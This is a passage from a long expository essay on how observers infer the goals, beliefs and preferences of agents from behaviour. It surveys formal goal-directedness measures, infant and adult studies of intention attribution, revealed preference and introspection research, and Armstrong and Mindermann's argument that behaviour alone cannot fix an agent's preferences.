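The score for the real goal mostly falls as the goal gets bigger, because more kinds of behaviour succeed, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. The score for the goal found by search hardly changes. The agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the real one does. The search therefore finds a narrower goal than the one the experimenters set. An observer could discover the mistake by blocking the nearest squares and seeing whether the agent goes to the others instead.

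With a single goal square, the goal found by the search did worse than the real goal, scoring 49 bits against 55. If the network could represent the real goal, the search missed a better answer.

The other experiment used agents that sometimes moved at random. As the chance of a random move rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the real goal fell from 3.5 bits to almost nothing, and the score found by search fell from 38 bits to about 0.1. Even the least erratic agent scored far below the perfect agent's 55 bits. This is probably because the exponential rule makes worse mistakes rarer, whereas these agents stepped off the cliff as readily as they made a harmless detour. The search could partly compensate by choosing a utility function that made such mistakes look minor. An observer who is wrong about how an agent errs can therefore attribute the wrong preferences to it.

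MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through some earlier state of the world, it scores at least as high for a goal about the earlier state as for a goal about the outcome. An agent that cares about next week will therefore also look as if it cares about tomorrow. The observer doesn't have to wait a week for evidence of a goal, but she can't tell from tomorrow's evidence whether the agent wants anything beyond tomorrow.

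The scores hold only for the conditions in which the observer measured them. Two agents that differ in a single early move may end up in different parts of the grid and get very different scores. Calculating a score also requires running other behaviours in the same environment, which nobody can do with a pulsar.

MacDermott and colleagues compare their measure with an earlier proposal by Zachary Kenton and others, who define an agent as a system that would adapt if the workings of its environment changed. This resembles the test of closing a street on the way to the airport. But Kenton's method requires the observer to label some variables in advance as workings of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues show that it finds an agent in one description of the mouse but not in an equivalent one. They think applying their own measure to deliberately altered environments might separate real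 goals from goals that happen to fit.

### Charging for the goal

A search for goals needs some restriction, because a utility function that rewards a system for doing exactly what it does would predict any fixed behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring only goals about outcomes, which is why they see little point in measuring a language model's goals by the text it writes. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

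*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways of producing a behaviour by chance. One picks every move at random. The other picks a goal at random and then finds a nearly optimal way to pursue it. The score is how many times more likely the second method is to produce the observed behaviour. In a world with ten positions and four moves from each, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible behaviours, all equally likely under random moves. If one random goal in 1,024 leads to the observed behaviour, the second method is 1,024 times as likely to produce it, which is a score of 10 bits as a base-2 logarithm.

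They tested this by training a classifier on 10,000 random worlds of that size. Half the behaviours were optimal for some goal and half were random. The most useful clue was whether the system stayed in place, which systems with goals did less often. This clue may not work in other worlds, since a system whose goal is to guard one spot would also stay in place.

Xu and Rivera describe their measure as similar to a simplified version of one by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment. Kosoy weighs the simplicity of a utility function against the rarity of programs that would do as well by it. In its simplest form, such a weighing is a subtraction of bits:

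score = −log₂(share of random programs that do at least as well) − bits needed to state the utility function

The utility function is the system's preference. The first term is its power, in much the same form as Yudkowsky's measure, and the second is the complexity penalty. If one random program in 2⁴⁰ would keep the wooden ball as close to the door as the visitor does, and stating this goal takes 10 bits, the visitor scores 40 − 10 = 30 bits.

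Counting programs rather than outcomes answers two objections to Yudkowsky's measure. A few lines of code can produce ten million alternating digits, so if random sampling favors shorter programs, many of the sampled programs will produce them and the power term stays small. Solving the same puzzle twice also no longer doubles a machine's score, because a program that can solve it once needs hardly any extra code to solve it again.

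As with the thirty coin flips, a goal that only repeats the behaviour gains nothing. To score well, a system needs a goal that is much shorter than the program pursuing it. For example, "checkmate the opponent" is usually much shorter than a program that can do it against good players.

But the planning program that was a problem for Orseau and colleagues is a problem here too. Anyone can turn a utility function into a program that pursues it by adding a general planner that, given unlimited time, searches every possible plan. The rarity of a program that does as well can therefore exceed the length of the utility function by at most the length of the planner, which is the highest score any system can get. A limit on running time would remove this ceiling, because the exhaustive planner would no longer finish.

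### Finding the agent first

The observer on the grid knows that the triangle is the system, what it can sense and how it can move, whereas the caretaker didn't even know whether her visitor was one person or two. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, try to do without a boundary drawn in advance. In their theory, a hypothesis describes the physical world and the results of computations together. A mathematical operation they call the *bridge transform* then determines, roughly, which computations the physical world is running. An agent can locate itself by finding where its own program runs.

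The theory restricts what an agent can want, because running more computations in the universe can never make an outcome worse for the agent. Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent that might see a red room, a green room, both or neither. It has to rank seeing both as best and seeing neither as worst, so an observer could never conclude that it would rather not see the red room. A reader asked how the theory could then describe people, who can imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy answered that she didn't know, and listed some possible solutions. About a year after the post appeared, she still considered this the strongest objection. The theory is so far only mathematics, and Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved that their agents would learn faster than conventional ones.

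### One behaviour, many minds

A mouse that turns left may want cheese and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid cheese and believe it is on the right. The grid-world tests rule out the second reading because the experimenters decide what the agent knows. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) let beliefs and goals vary together and ask how many combinations still fit the agent's behaviour.

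They give the observer far more evidence than the caretaker had. The observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. To attribute a mind to it, she imagines an environment that the system believes it is in and a success signal that the system may not be able to see. She may attribute these beliefs and this goal if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once in the imagined environment.

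Every system passes this test for some imagined environment. A system that acts at random passes if success doesn't depend on what it does. If a system always responds to the same history in the same way, the observer can even imagine an environment in which no other behaviour does as well, because any departure would permanently rule out success. Dennett's lectern would then count as a rational agent that believes it must never move by itself. Random behaviour can't be uniquely best, because if it is best to choose between two moves by tossing a coin, always making either move is just as good.

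McGregor and colleagues call this a "no-go theorem" of a sort and present it as a challenge to Orseau's approach. In a companion paper with the proofs, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) doubt that agents can be distinguished from non-agents by behaviour, even in principle. The theorem doesn't overturn the grid results, because those compare two short lists of hypotheses, and neither includes the odd belief attributed to the lectern. An observer who compares description lengths can also dismiss that belief, because it only restates what the lectern does. But description length won't help her choose between a mouse that wants cheese and one that is wrong about where the cheese is, if the two descriptions are about equally long. McGregor and colleagues admit that their theory cannot yet rank the interpretations it allows.

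Even a permitted interpretation may not show what the system should expect. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first move and entering room X, and otherwise fails and enters room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. On its second move, action A would succeed in X and action B in Y. Since the system needs to succeed only once, it should do B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. An observer might conclude that the system believed it was in Y, although it was nine times as likely to be in X. McGregor and colleagues show that one can always describe a fully rational system as updating its beliefs by Bayes's theorem and also assuming at each step that it has not yet succeeded.

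They suspect that the limits of real minds will provide a way to rank the readings, and an old puzzle about an absent-minded driver shows why those limits matter. The driver lives off the second of two identical exits and can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always takes an exit, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses his home. His best option is to toss a coin at each exit, which gets him home a quarter of the time. An observer who knew about his forgetfulness could use the coin tosses as evidence of where he wanted to go, while one who assumed he had a perfect memory would see no reason for them.

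An observer can also look inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that she knows a machine's internal states and how they change. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of its environment.) She assigns a belief to each internal state, then checks that whenever an input changes the state, the new belief is the one Bayes's theorem requires, and that the machine's outputs are the best actions given its beliefs and goal. This rules out many readings that fit the outward behaviour. But the beliefs only have to be consistent, and they may be wrong about the real environment. A machine with no outputs can pass the first check even under a reading in which it believes it is influencing the world. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor had earlier found that readings of this kind, where they exist, are not unique.

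More experiments on the mouse won't settle the matter either. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the right and the mouse follows, she can still say that it hates cheese and believes its eyes show everything on the wrong side. She can reasonably reject this because an animal whose eyes misled it so badly would rarely have lived long enough to breed. But that reason depends on what she knows about animals, which she couldn't have learned from any record of the mouse's movements.

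## Moving shapes and infants: how people infer wants and abilities

People usually settle quickly on one account of what a moving thing wants. Few people who saw the mouse run to the cheese would consider that it might hate cheese and be misled by its eyes. Psychologists have studied how people make these inferences using films of simple moving shapes.

### Two triangles and a disc

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed three groups of undergraduate women a film lasting about two and a half minutes. They made it by moving cardboard cutouts of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc slightly between exposures. The only other figure was a rectangle with a section that opened and closed like a door. The triangles collide several times, the large one follows the disc around inside the rectangle, the small one and the disc leave together, and the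 large one hits the rectangle's walls until they break.

The experimenters asked the first group, 34 women, to write down what happened in the film. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The others all described the shapes as living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The experimenters asked the second group, 36 women, to treat the shapes as people. In this group, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the rectangle because it was afraid or wanted protection.

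Heider and Simmel used words such as "chases" in their own summary of the film because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. Naming a motive shortened the description because it linked several movements. For example, when the large triangle entered the rectangle, viewers said it was going after the disc, which also explained the chase that followed.

When a shape and the door moved together, viewers always said that the shape was moving the door. Heider and Simmel attribute this to the rest of the film, in which the shapes often move alone and the door never does. They expected viewers to say that the door was pushing the triangle if the door had moved by itself and the triangle had not.

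The third group, 44 women, saw the film backwards and was also told to treat the shapes as people. All but two did so, but their stories varied much more. One woman saw a man trapped by Fate, another saw a prisoner escaping his executioner, and another saw two parents quarrelling over a child. Each story made sense of the whole film, so fitting events already seen is weak evidence that a story is right. Nobody asked the viewers to predict what the shapes would do next.

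### An obstacle disappears

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) tested the predictions of infants who were too young to state them. They used *habituation*, in which experimenters repeat a scene until an infant loses interest, then change it and measure how long the infant looks. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect.

In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, Csibra (2003) describes an experiment he helped to run and a later one with younger infants. A ball on a screen repeatedly jumped over an obstacle to reach another ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. In one test the ball made the same jump over the empty space, and in the other it went straight to the second ball. Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer at the jump.

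An infant who had learned only how the ball moved should have been more surprised by the straight path, because the ball had never taken it before. But an infant who had learned that the ball was trying to reach the other ball efficiently should have expected the straight path. The caretaker used the same kind of test when she laid a plank across the storeroom floor to tell a visitor from a slope.

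Infants might also have looked longer at the jump because jumps are more interesting to watch. To check, the experimenters showed other infants the same jump with the obstacle behind the ball, where it wasn't in the way. These infants did not look longer at the jump in the tests, so the jump alone could not explain the result.

Infants can also infer a goal they never see anyone reach. In another of Csibra's films, a small ball went through a narrow gap between two barriers, and a big ball followed, going around them. The small ball left the screen before the big one could catch it. When the experimenters widened the gap, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the big ball still took the detour than if it went through.

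The infants may have managed all this without attributing a mind to anything. Csibra argues that they take a *teleological stance*, which relates an action to its surroundings and end state but not to beliefs or desires. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates the difference with the chicken that crossed the road. "To get to the other side" gives only the end state, while saying that the chicken wanted to be there adds a mental state. If the chicken can see the whole road, both explanations lead to the same prediction. An observer could test whether attributing a mental state improves her predictions only with a chicken that has a false belief, such as one that doesn't know a gate is closed.

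### Planning in reverse

Adults can give numerical answers, so experimenters can compare their inferences with a calculation. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start with a model of how an agent plans a route to a goal and use Bayes's theorem to reason back from the route:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

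The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the likelihood, which comes from the planning model, and the second is the prior probability of the goal. The planner usually takes shorter routes but sometimes makes mistakes. The parameter β determines how often it makes mistakes, and represents power in the same way as λ in the exponential rule.

Volunteers watched a dot move through a maze that contained three possible goals, A, B and C. In some mazes, a wall in the dot's way had a gap that gave a shortcut to B. Suppose an agent heading for A goes around the wall 60% of the time, and one heading for B 30% of the time. If A and B are equally likely to begin with, seeing the dot go around the wall makes A twice as likely as B. In one such case, the volunteers rated A nearly twice as likely, even when the dot's latest moves fitted both goals equally well.

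Baker and colleagues compared four models with people's average ratings in three tasks. In the first, people judged the dot's goal while it was still moving. In the second, they judged what the goal had been at an earlier point on the path. In the third, they saw some paths and then judged which way the dot would go from a new starting point. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

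| Model of the goal | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the dot last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model is a shortcut that uses only the latest move. It did almost as well as the best model in the first task because most paths pointed clearly to one goal. In the third task, only the model that allows for stops on the way came close to people's judgements. The study gives good evidence that people use more than the latest move, but no single model of goals matched their judgements in every task, which Baker and colleagues regard as a puzzle.

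In these models, the estimate of an agent's power also depends on which preferences the observer considers possible. If the goal is fixed, every detour counts as a mistake, and the fixed-goal model matched people's ratings in the first task best with a β of 0.5. When the goal could change, the best β was 2. At a β of 0.5, an agent chooses an option worth one unit more only about 1.6 times as often as the alternative, compared with about seven times at 2. The same dot therefore looks less competent to an observer who assumes its goal is fixed than to one who allows that the goal might change.

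An observer who allows too many goals can explain away every mistake. If a man wanders slightly on his way home, she could say he wanted to visit each spot he passed. In the third task, people inferred a deliberate stop only when the dot went well out of its way and passed through the same place from different starting points. The model with stops behaved similarly because it gave extra goals a lower prior probability.

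These experiments don't test how people decide whether something has a mind. The experimenters told the volunteers that the dots were intelligent aliens and usually marked the possible goals. Baker's volunteers therefore didn't have to judge whether a path came from an agent or a device, as the program that classified paths on a grid did.

### Unwilling or unable

Baker's models assume that every agent finds a step equally costly. In ordinary life an action may be easy for one person and impossible for another, so an observer has to infer abilities along with wants. In 2016 Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues proposed that people do this with a *naive utility calculus*, an intuitive version of the economist's weighing of benefits against costs. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, express its central assumption as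 a subtraction:

utility = reward of the goal − cost of the action

People expect others to choose the action with the highest utility, meaning its reward minus its cost. The reward depends on what someone wants, and the cost depends on both the person and the situation. A toddler and her father may want a toy on a high shelf equally, but the toddler needs far more effort to get it.

Suppose a babysitter sees a toddler, Mia, leave the room without taking the toy on the shelf. The babysitter has just met her and thinks there is a 50% chance she wants the toy and, independently, a 50% chance she can reach it. Mia has a 90% chance of getting the toy if she wants it and can reach it, and a 10% chance otherwise. Later the babysitter puts the toy on the floor, where Mia has a 90% chance of picking it up if she wants it and a 10% chance if she doesn't.

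| What the babysitter has seen | Mia wants the toy | Mia can reach the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Mia leaves the toy on the shelf | 36% | 36% |
| Later she picks it up from the floor | 83% | 17% |
| Or she ignores it on the floor | 6% | 48% |

The first failure lowers both probabilities equally, because either a lack of interest or a lack of reach would explain it. If Mia then picks the toy up from the floor, she probably wanted it before and couldn't reach it. If she ignores it, her lack of interest explains the earlier failure, and the babysitter has learned almost nothing about Mia's reach.

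The caretaker could use this method if her four jars were in order on only one morning in five. She would leave two jars on the shelf, which are easier to put in order. A clumsy visitor that wanted order every night should then succeed on most nights. A skilled visitor that rarely cared would leave the jars to chance on the other nights, and two jars end up in order by chance half the time, so she should find them in order on only about six mornings in ten. The test assumes that the visitor cares as much about two jars as about four.

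Liu and colleagues tested whether infants make a similar inference in three experiments with 80 ten-month-olds. In the first, an animated character jumped over a low barrier to reach a square but refused to jump a medium one. To reach a triangle, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. The infants then saw the character choose between the two shapes on level ground. If jumping the low, medium and high barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the square must be worth between 1 and 2 units to the character and the triangle between 2 and 3, so it should choose the triangle.

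The infants looked longer when it chose the square. Across all three experiments, they looked for an average of 27 seconds at that choice and 22 seconds at the other. The character had approached each target equally often, so counting its visits could not have revealed a preference. The result was the same in the second experiment, which replaced the barriers with ramps to control for the distance and speed of the jumps, and in the third, which used gaps in the ground so that greater effort did not mean going higher.

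The character jumped the medium barrier for the triangle, so its refusal to jump it for the square can't mean that it was unable to. Its refusal to jump the high barrier is ambiguous, since it may have been unable to jump that high or thought the triangle wasn't worth the effort. The experiment shows that infants can infer how much a character wants something when they have evidence of what it can do, but not that they can work out both when they start out knowing neither.

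Somewhat older infants also consider what limits a person's choices. In an experiment that Csibra describes, fourteen-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most of them later copied her if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been holding a blanket around her shoulders. They apparently thought she had chosen to use her head in the first case, but had used it in the second because her hands were busy, which gave them no reason to do the same.

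### A hand behind the screen

In all these films, the infants could see the agent. Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005), in *Secret Agents*, tested whether infants would infer an unseen agent, as the caretaker did. When a beanbag flew out from behind a screen, infants of ten and twelve months expected to find a human hand there and not another inanimate object. Infants who had already been shown that the moving object could move by itself inferred no hidden agent. Kominsky (2022), in *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, reports that infants also don't expect a hand when the flying object has fur, eyes and legs.

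The infants inferred an agent when the object needed an outside cause, but not when they had a simpler explanation. Similarly, the caretaker would have no reason to infer a visitor if she had seen the jars move by themselves. But her inference was harder, because hands move a large share of the things an infant sees every day, while she had to suppose an unknown kind of mind. The beanbag experiment doesn't test whether infants would infer such a mind.

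### Do people suppose agents too readily?

Some psychologists think that people tend to see agents where there are none. Defenders of this view often argue that evolution favored this tendency because mistaking the wind for a predator does less harm than mistaking a predator for the wind. Suppose a rustle in the grass has one chance in 200 of being a predator, running away does 1 unit of harm, and getting caught does 1,000. Staying put has an expected harm of 5 units, so it is better to run. Someone who runs at every rustle will run from nothing 199 times out of 200, even if she knows the odds exactly. Frequent false alarms therefore don't prove that people overestimate the chance of an agent.

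The shape films are weak evidence of error too. Heider and Simmel studied what made viewers interpret the film as they did, not whether the interpretations were right, and they never asked whether anyone believed that a triangle had feelings. The movements did have a purpose, since the experimenters had planned them. Heberlein and Adolphs, whom Baker and colleagues cite, provide better evidence of an automatic habit. They found that films of this kind give adults an impression of mental states even when the adults are told not to interpret them that way. The habit is not universal, though. A patient known as SM, who had damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain, described the shapes mostly by how they moved.

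Theriault and Young's *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology* describes a case in which the habit may have been harmful. In 1997 Kasparov played a match against the IBM computer Deep Blue. Near the end of the first game, which Kasparov was winning, a bug made the program pick a move at random, and it played a strange, self-destructive rook move. According to Nate Silver, the move unsettled Kasparov because he thought Deep Blue might be hiding its strength or seeing much further ahead than he had believed. He later accused IBM of letting a grandmaster choose some of the moves.

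Kasparov had good reason to treat Deep Blue as trying to win, since that predicted most of its play. If Silver is right, Kasparov's mistake was to look for a purpose in a blunder. He overestimated the machine's power, which is a different error from seeing an agent where there is none.

Theriault and Young also report an experiment by Waytz and colleagues with films of robots. People who earned money for correctly predicting what a robot would do next rated it as having more of a mind than people who simply watched did. The ratings covered consciousness and emotions as well as intentions. Supposing that a robot intends to put the dishes away can help predict its actions, but supposing that it has emotions is unlikely to improve a guess about which cupboard it will choose. This looks more like over-attribution, because the viewers attributed more to the robot than they needed to predict its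 actions.

Infants seem to attribute goals readily but selectively. Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, found evidence that five-month-olds attribute a goal to a box that moves by itself. But the infants who saw a ball jump over nothing did not treat the jump as a way of reaching the other ball. Beier and Carey (2013) likewise found that context affects whether infants treat something as an agent when they watch it respond to someone else. To show that people suppose agents *too* readily, experimenters would have to use many cases in which they know whether an agent is present and count both misses and false alarms.

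### Helpers and hinderers

In a well-known 2007 study, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants aged six to ten months a circle with cartoon eyes struggling to climb a hill. A square pushed it up, and a triangle pushed it back down. The infants later reached for the square more often, and many psychologists concluded that the infants understood what each shape was trying to do and liked the helper better. Experimenters have since tested the finding on a much larger scale.

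ManyBabies 4, a joint project of 37 laboratories, repeated the experiment and published its results in 2025. About 49% of the infants who watched the struggling climber chose the helper, as expected if they chose at random. This is evidence against an early preference for helpers, at least in this experiment. It doesn't show whether the infants understood that the circle wanted to reach the top, because they could have understood this and not cared who helped.

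ManyBabies 4 did not test the jumping ball, the barriers of different heights or the hidden hand. The evidence for those comes from much smaller studies, although Wagner and Carey repeated the chasing-ball experiment in 2002 and got the same result. All of these studies depend on the assumption that infants look longer because something violated their expectations. The helper result did not replicate, and that is a reason to repeat these experiments in many laboratories too, starting with the obstacle experiment because it most directly tests whether infants predict an action from a goal.

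## A person who does not know what she wants: unconscious and irrational preferences

Unlike an infant watching a ball on a screen, someone observing an adult can ask her what she wants, but her answer may not match what she does. Ruth, for example, says she wants to save money. Every payday she moves £200 into a savings account, but in eleven of the past twelve months she withdrew and spent it before the next payday.

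Anyone forecasting Ruth's balance should rely on this record, not on what she says. The participant in the 2013 LessWrong debate would say that she prefers spending whether or not she knows it, because only a mind's effects on its surroundings matter. That preference predicts her balance. But she also moves the money into savings every month and tells her friends that she wants to save, and a simple preference for spending predicts neither of these actions.

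According to what the participant called "rational choice theory", Ruth is fully rational and simply likes putting money into savings on paydays and taking it out during sales. The participant contrasted this with an approach in which we compare what she does with what her ideal self would want, and call the difference irrational. Her ideal self is the best compromise between keeping her present psychology and improving her understanding of herself and the world. Her ideal values are the preferences she would show if her conscious desires fully controlled her actions and were the desires this self would choose on reflection. The participant thought people judge one another this way because they care more about desires they consciously feel than about unconscious dispositions.

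In a simple economic model, someone like Ruth counts anything that comes later at 60% of its value. Say a coat in a sale is worth 10 to her and the savings are worth 14. On payday both are still in the future, so she counts them as 6 and 8.4 and plans to save. On the day of the sale the coat counts for its full 10 and the savings still count for 8.4, so she buys the coat. One ranking and one percentage explain both the plan and the lapse, and the same percentage might explain why she pays for a gym she never visits. This could take fewer bits to describe than a separate preference for every kind of day. But an observer could call the 60% either a bias or a taste for having things now. If it is a taste, Ruth is rational again, though the forecast is the same either way.

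### What a shopping basket reveals

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers based on what they buy, without any measure of what they feel. Economists call this approach *revealed preference*. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she shows that she prefers the first. She contradicts herself if she later buys the second when she could have afforded the first.

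Suppose that in January a meal out costs £20 and a book £10, and Ruth spends £100 on four meals and two books. She could have bought two meals and five books for £90, so she apparently prefers the basket with more meals. In February a meal costs £10 and a book £20. She now spends £120 on two meals and five books, although she could have bought four meals and two books for £80. If she always prefers more to less, no fixed ranking of baskets explains both choices.

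Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite list of purchases contains no such contradiction, either between two baskets or in a cycle of three or more, then some utility function fits them all. He later measured inconsistency by the share of her budget a shopper would have to be wasting for her choices to be consistent. Ruth's two choices become compatible if the observer assumes she wastes about 10%.

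Behaviour can therefore fail a test of rationality, but only if the observer assumes that tastes stay the same. If Ruth came to like books more in February, she did nothing inconsistent. The test is also easy to pass. Someone who spends all her money each month while wishing she could save may still make perfectly consistent choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) accept that revealed preference is often a useful approximation, but point out that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't prove that someone wanted to fail.

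### The reasons people give

The observer could ask Ruth why she keeps emptying the account, but people are often wrong about why they do things. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. In a similar experiment, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also favoured the right.

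An influence that people fail to notice is not always a preference. An observer could say that these shoppers unconsciously preferred things on the right, but Nisbett and Wilson suggest that they may instead have had a habit of shopping around, and held off choosing the early items in favour of later ones. Having shoppers start from the right would distinguish the two explanations, because the habit would then favour the pair on the left.

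In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some learned pairs such as "ocean–moon", and the experimenters later asked them to name a detergent. Learning the related pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the pairs but gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide. When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that they had probably had an effect. But the number who said so had little to do with the number affected. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others the number who reported one was more than twice the number who had probably been influenced.

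Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own behaviour with everyday theories about what usually causes such behaviour. In one supporting test, people read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib made no measurable difference to how moving readers found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read the description thought it had made the passage more moving. Readers who hadn't seen the description predicted almost the same effect. If Ruth explains herself in this way, she is taking the intentional stance toward herself, and her friends might guess her reasons about as well as she can.

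These experiments don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to make mistakes, although they add that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Critics found inappropriate statistical tests in some of this work. When they reanalysed one experiment by Nisbett and a colleague, they found clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment tests whether people know what caused a decision, which is different from being aware of deciding. Ruth might know that she wants a coat without knowing that the shop's music made her want it.

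In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues came closer to testing whether people know their own preferences. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In three of fifteen rounds, the experimenter secretly switched the photographs and then asked the participant to explain the choice while looking at the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at once, and at most 26% even counting later suspicions. Some justified the choice with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

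In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment but first had an interviewer help some participants describe in detail how they had chosen. These participants noticed 80% of the switches. People may therefore know more about their choices than they say when asked a quick question. Most people also care little about choosing between two strangers' faces, so many participants may barely have had a preference.

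Questions can also change what someone wants. Once a customer like Dennett's has had to turn a vague wish for baked beans into an exact number, he has a reason to stick to it, because he wants to keep his word. Ruth may have wanted only to worry less about money until a bank's form asked for a monthly amount and she typed "200". Her failure to save £200 would then be weak evidence of a hidden wish to spend, because she never had so exact a wish to save. In a 2014 study, Johansson and colleagues found that people who had accepted a switched photograph as their own choice were more likely to choose that face later. Explaining a choice they had not made seems to have helped create a preference.

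Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger (2005) tested whether something people don't notice can change how much they want a drink. Participants judged whether neutral faces were male or female. Just before each face, the experimenters flashed a happy or an angry one for about a sixtieth of a second, too briefly for participants to report it. Thirsty participants then poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces than after angry ones, and thirsty participants in a second experiment were willing to pay more for the drink. Their ratings of their own mood did not change.

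The experiments used only a few dozen students each, the effect was strongest in those who were thirsty, and a mood scale can miss a slight feeling. Even if the result is right, the participants presumably knew that they wanted a drink, though they didn't know what had made them want it more. None of these studies found a preference that someone acted on for years without noticing, which is what the observer would have to suppose in Ruth's case. Such a preference would count as much as a conscious one if it predicted her behaviour equally well. The observer would treat what Ruth says about it as more behaviour to predict.

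### Any preference fits

Suppose the observer stops asking questions and instead learns what Ruth would do in every situation she could face. Armstrong and Mindermann assume this much knowledge to see what would remain unknown. They call the complete list of what Ruth would do her *policy*. They represent her preferences as a *reward function*, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A *planner* is the procedure, good or bad, that turns preferences into a policy.

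In a small version of the problem, Ruth faces only two situations, a payday and a sale, and can save or spend in each. This gives her four possible policies. Suppose there are also four possible sets of preferences, depending on which action she would rather take in each situation. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each set of preferences, so there are 4⁴, or 256, possible planners and 1,024 possible pairs of a planner and a set of preferences.

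The observer then learns Ruth's full policy, which is to save on paydays and spend in sales. For each set of preferences, 64 planners produce this policy, because the observation fixes what the planner does with that set but not what it does with the other three. The observation therefore rules out three quarters of the pairs, in equal numbers for each set of preferences. If all the pairs were equally likely at first, the four sets of preferences are still equally likely, and the observer has learned nothing about what Ruth wants.

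More generally, any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always does what Ruth does, and the pair will fit her behaviour perfectly.

Other misleading pairs do use the preferences. A perfect maximiser of a reward function R acts exactly like a perfect minimiser of −R. Suppose spending in a sale is worth 0.6 under R and saving is worth 0.2. The maximiser spends. Under −R, spending is worth −0.6 and saving −0.2, so the minimiser also spends. The same holds for lifetime plans, because changing the sign of every reward turns the best plan into the worst.

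The planner doesn't have to be perfect either. For any planner, one can define an opposite that treats each reward function as the original would treat its negative. Reversing both the planner and the preferences therefore leaves behavior unchanged. If Ruth wants to save but often gives in to temptation, an imaginary twin with the opposite preferences could be so bad at satisfying them that she behaves exactly as Ruth does.

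This would matter to anyone who had to act on Ruth's behalf. Suppose her bank can lock her savings or leave them open, and the choice she wants is worth 1 to her and the other −1. If the bank knew nothing about her preferences, it could toss a coin, which would be worth 0 on average. Compared with the right choice, the coin toss would lose 1 on average, half of what the wrong choice would lose. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that, whatever a helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

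### Counting the bits of a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't use description length to dismiss Ruth's twin, even though it was enough to dismiss a mind that wanted one random string of coin flips. They measure each pair of a planner and a reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces both, and they construct three pairs that nobody would accept as a description of a person.

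| What the planner does | What the preferences are |
|---|---|
| Whatever Ruth does, regardless of preferences | None |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what Ruth does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what Ruth does, 0 for anything else |

Suppose the shortest pair that fits Ruth's behaviour takes L bits. A program can compute her policy from this pair by giving the preferences to the planner, and can then build any of the three pairs in the table from her policy. Each step takes only a few extra instructions. If these instructions take c bits in total, each pair in the table takes at most L + c bits. The reasonable description of Ruth is therefore at most c bits shorter than any of them. The description of her twin adds only two minus signs, so it is at most slightly longer than the description of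 Ruth.

If the minus signs took only 10 bits, a strict preference for shorter programs would still favour Ruth over her twin by about a thousand to one. But the choice of language could reverse this. Many engineers write their problems as minimisation problems, and in a language designed for them the minimiser's program might be shorter. More observations of Ruth would never correct a bad choice of language, because she and her twin do the same things.

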